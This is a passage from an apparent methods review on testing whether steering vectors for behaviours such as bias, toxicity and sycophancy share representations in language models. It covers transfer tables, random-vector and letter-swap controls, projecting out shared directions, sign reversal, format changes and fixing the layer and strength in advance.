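The set of questions a vector was applied to predicted its effect better than the set it came from. Across the three sets, the effect of a transferred vector had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the target set's own vector, and 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect on its original set. Some of the 0.97 is due to measuring both effects on the same questions, and the correlation falls to 0.75 when they are measured on separate halves. Nguyen and colleagues don't report any tests with random vectors, so almost any vector might have increased mentions of the hint on MMLU.

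### A transfer table in four versions

Measuring every vector's effect on every behavior avoids relying on the angles between vectors, but the same table of results can have several explanations. For example, an experimenter might make one vector each for bias, toxicity and sycophancy, and subtract them one at a time from a model's activations. All three benchmarks in this example offer two options, A and B, and score how often the model chooses the undesirable one.

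The table shows four possible outcomes. Each cell gives the changes in the bias, toxicity and sycophancy scores, in that order, in percentage points. For the last row, the experimenter swaps the option letters, so that the undesirable answer is labeled B instead of A, but still scores answers by their meaning.

| Intervention | Separate effects | Shared effects | Random vector works too | Effects follow the letter |
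|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias vector | −20 / 0 / 0 | −20 / −20 / −20 | −20 / −20 / −20 | −20 / −20 / −20 |
| Toxicity vector | 0 / −20 / 0 | −20 / −20 / −20 | −20 / −20 / −20 | −20 / −20 / −20 |
| Sycophancy vector | 0 / 0 / −20 | −20 / −20 / −20 | −20 / −20 / −20 | −20 / −20 / −20 |
| Random vector of equal length | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | −20 / −20 / −20 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Any of the three vectors, letters swapped | Same as before | Same as before | Same as before | +20 / +20 / +20 |

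Separate effects favor the explanation that each behavior has its own direction. They don't show that each vector changes what its name suggests, since the bias vector could work by making the model abstain and the sycophancy vector by making it disagree. There could also be a modest effect where a cell shows zero, because with 300 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error of a score is about 3 points.

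The largest real table looks most like this version. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied CAA to the seven behaviors from the original study in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj tested each vector on the other six behaviors at seven depths, for 1,176 measurements in total. On average, a vector changed the probability of another behavior's answer by 0.036 at the depth where transfer was greatest, and by 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. Vectors tuned for their own behaviors changed the probability of those behaviors' answers by 0.124 on average. The comparison is rough because the steering strengths differed, and the seven behaviors don't include bias or toxicity.

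Raj also tested whether cosine similarity predicted transfer. Its correlation with the signed effect was 0.29, so vectors that pointed the same way tended slightly to push the other behavior the same way. The correlation between the size of the cosine and the size of the effect was only 0.04.

Shared effects are harder to interpret because they have several possible causes. The behaviors might share a direction, training might have linked them, or the vectors might share a shortcut such as general caution. Shared effects do count against fully separate directions, unless the examples used to make each vector also contained the other behaviors.

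Swapping the letters would not rule out one such shortcut, a vector that just strengthens the model's existing preferences. Such a vector would improve all three scores in a model that usually prefers acceptable answers. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) made a vector intended to favor correct answers and tested it on BBQ and a safety benchmark in Gemma 3 4B. It favored the correct answer when the unsteered model already preferred that answer, and the wrong answer when the model preferred the wrong one. To check for this, the experimenter could report results separately for questions on which the unsteered model preferred the undesirable answer.

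If a random vector also works, the most likely explanation is that disrupting the model is enough to improve its benchmark scores. *CogBias* found a pattern close to this across different kinds of cognitive bias. But the disruption could hide a specific effect of the learned vector, so the test is worth repeating with weaker steering.

### How good is a random vector as a control?

An experimenter needs to compare a learned vector with both a random vector and no steering. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector lowered the target measure by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The learned vector could both raise and lower the measure, and by much more, so it clearly had an effect that the random vector did not. Comparing the learned vector only with no steering would have mixed this effect with the one that a random vector also produces.

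Random vectors can also be too weak a baseline. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model against sycophancy with a vector that changed the difference between the answers' logits by 4.23 on average. They compared it with three kinds of vectors, 320 of each, all scaled to have about the same effect on the model's predictions for unrelated prompts.

| Comparison vectors | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Number that beat the original |
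|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 |
| The original contrast pairs with random signs | 4.12 | 4 |

For the last kind, they reversed each pair's difference with probability one half before averaging. This is meant to destroy the connection with sycophancy while keeping everything else about the examples. It often fails, because the average may still point along much the same line as the original. All four vectors that beat the original had cosine similarities above 0.80 with it. Random directions, by contrast, are almost perpendicular to the learned vector, which makes them easy to beat.

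The average effect of random vectors can also be misleading. Raj's random and shuffled controls had average effects close to zero, but a random vector is as likely to point one way as the other, so large effects in opposite directions cancel out. The spread is more informative. Raj compares each learned vector with the top of the control distribution, but uses only 20 control vectors of each kind. The random row in the invented table should therefore give the range of effects from many vectors.

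### When the effect follows the letter

The last column of the invented table suggests a shared artifact, because the vectors promote a letter regardless of what it stands for. Gao and colleagues found this in their experiment on social norms. They made the vectors with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then kept the vectors fixed and tried the other five ways of assigning the letters to those meanings.

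With the original letters, steering shifted the log-likelihoods of the answers by 4.63 in the intended direction. After the experimenters reassigned the letters, the shift was still 3.00 to 4.13 toward the original letter, but −0.97 to 2.18 toward the original meaning, so under some assignments steering made the wrong judgment more likely. When they computed the vectors before the question and options appeared, the effect on the letters almost vanished.

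The result varied by dataset and model. On a second dataset of social judgments, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter under every reassignment. In a more detailed version of the first test, the effect also followed the meaning more in Qwen, but it followed the letter more in the other three models.

If a vector's effect follows the letter, that vector isn't evidence that the behaviors share a representation. They may still share one, which another vector might reveal. A vector that passes the letter test may still rely on some other shortcut.

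### Removing what the vectors share

If the vectors show shared effects and pass these controls, the next step is to remove their common component and measure both behaviors again. This test can separate cases that have the same cosine similarity. For example, v_A = (2, 1, 0) and v_B = (2, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and share the component (2, 0, 0). If both behaviors have the readout (1, 0, 0), removing that component eliminates both effects. If the readouts are (0, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1) for B, removing it changes neither effect.

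In practice, the experimenter doesn't know which part the two vectors have in common. The obvious estimate is their average, (2, 0.5, 0.5), but removing that direction leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5). These remainders are always exact opposites when the two vectors are different but equal in length. With the separate readouts above, removing the average halves each vector's proper effect and creates an interaction that wasn't there before, in which each vector pushes the other behavior the wrong way.

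It is better to estimate the common direction from other behaviors, as Li and Kasneci did when they averaged directions from three behaviors and tested the result on a fourth. For a single concept in several settings, *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) instead learns a shared direction and separate components together, but makes them perpendicular by design.

Removing a direction from a vector also shortens the vector, which may by itself weaken the effect. If the vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the removed direction, it keeps only 60% of its length. The experimenter has to allow for this, and can make the comparison fair by restoring the vector's length or by removing an equally large component in an unrelated direction from another copy.

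If removing the common direction at a layer eliminates both effects, they depend on that direction at that layer, but the test doesn't show what the direction means. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, nearly all of the effect depended on a small part of the vector, and that part controlled answer letters. If both effects survive, they don't depend on the common direction, but the vectors may still act through the same mechanism later in the model. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing one of two perpendicular directions can weaken the model's expression of the other in later layers.

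### Reversing the sign

As in the protein experiment, adding and subtracting a vector should have roughly opposite effects if the vector controls the behavior, and similar effects if it only damages the model. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, reversing the anti-sycophancy vector changed its effect from 4.23 to −3.90, which is nearly equal and opposite.

Raj's tests on free-form answers show how this can fail. GPT-5.6 Sol rated each response from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behavior.

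| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved in opposite directions when the vector was added and subtracted. Hallucination increased in both cases, which suggests that both interventions made the model less reliable. An experimenter who tried only addition would have seen the expected increase.

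If two behaviors share a representation, reversing the vector should change the sign of every effect in its row of the transfer table, including the effects on other behaviors. This result isn't enough to establish a shared representation, because the effects of a vector that favors one answer letter or makes the model more cautious will usually reverse too. An asymmetric result doesn't always mean that the vector damaged the model, since a model that already refuses nearly every harmful request has little room to refuse more.

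### Changing the format

Free-form answers have no option letters, so a vector that works in both multiple-choice and free-form formats must do more than promote a letter. Gao and colleagues repeated the original CAA tests for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy on two Llama 2 models. The hallucination vector increased hallucination in both formats. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no detectable effect on free-form text. The sycophancy vector clearly increased sycophancy in free-form text but not in multiple-choice answers.

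Raj's newer results agree with those of Gao and colleagues that sycophancy vectors work in free-form text and that refusal vectors are less dependable, but the results differ on hallucination. The two studies used different models, steering strengths and judges. Gao and colleagues checked their judges against human ratings and found close agreement, but Raj did no such check.

Researchers usually change the format to test whether a vector still affects its own behavior. To test for sharing, they would need to repeat the entire table in the new format. If the bias vector reduces sycophancy on multiple-choice questions but not in conversation, while the sycophancy vector works in both, the apparent link probably comes from the multiple-choice format. If the bias vector also reduces sycophancy in conversation, a broad tendency such as disagreeing more often could still explain the link.

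### Fixing the layer and strength in advance

Choosing the best setting separately for every cell of the table would make many results look good by chance. When testing each vector on its own behavior, Raj avoided this by choosing the layer and strength on one set of questions and then testing them unchanged on a second set. The average effect was 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second, and the interventions ranked in almost the same order on both, so these effects are not artifacts of the search.

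Side effects were less predictable. Raj limited how much each intervention could lower scores on three tests of general ability. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 9 of 24 interventions both worked and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did. Some of those failures may be due to the cautious statistical criterion rather than real damage.

In the transfer measurements, Raj fixed the push at 20% of the typical length of an activation and reported results at all seven depths. Average transfer at the strongest depth was two to six times the average at the others, so reporting only that depth would have made transfer look much stronger. Choosing a single depth in advance could miss a link that appears at another, so it's better to choose several and report them all.

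Fixed settings can show that an effect is repeatable, but not what causes it.

### Comparing models with and without a link

The tests so far examine a model whose internal organization nobody knows. An experimenter could instead create a link and see what changes, as Hahm and colleagues did with their invented characters. For bias and sycophancy, this could mean training two copies of the same base model on equal amounts of text. In one set of documents, the same characters would flatter people and stereotype them. In the other, both traits would be just as common but unrelated. If the sycophancy vector then increased stereotyping only in the first model, the pairing in the documents must have caused it.

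This is the most direct way to show that training can link two behaviors, but it doesn't show that the same link exists in ordinary models. To test that, researchers could compare transfer tables from before and after each stage of a real model's training. If a link appeared at one stage, that would be good evidence that the stage produced it. It wouldn't show which part of the training data was responsible, because each stage changes many things at once.

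Models in which two behaviors have been deliberately linked can also show how reliable the other tests are. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the link remained after the overlap between the vectors was removed, so a test of overlap alone would have missed it.
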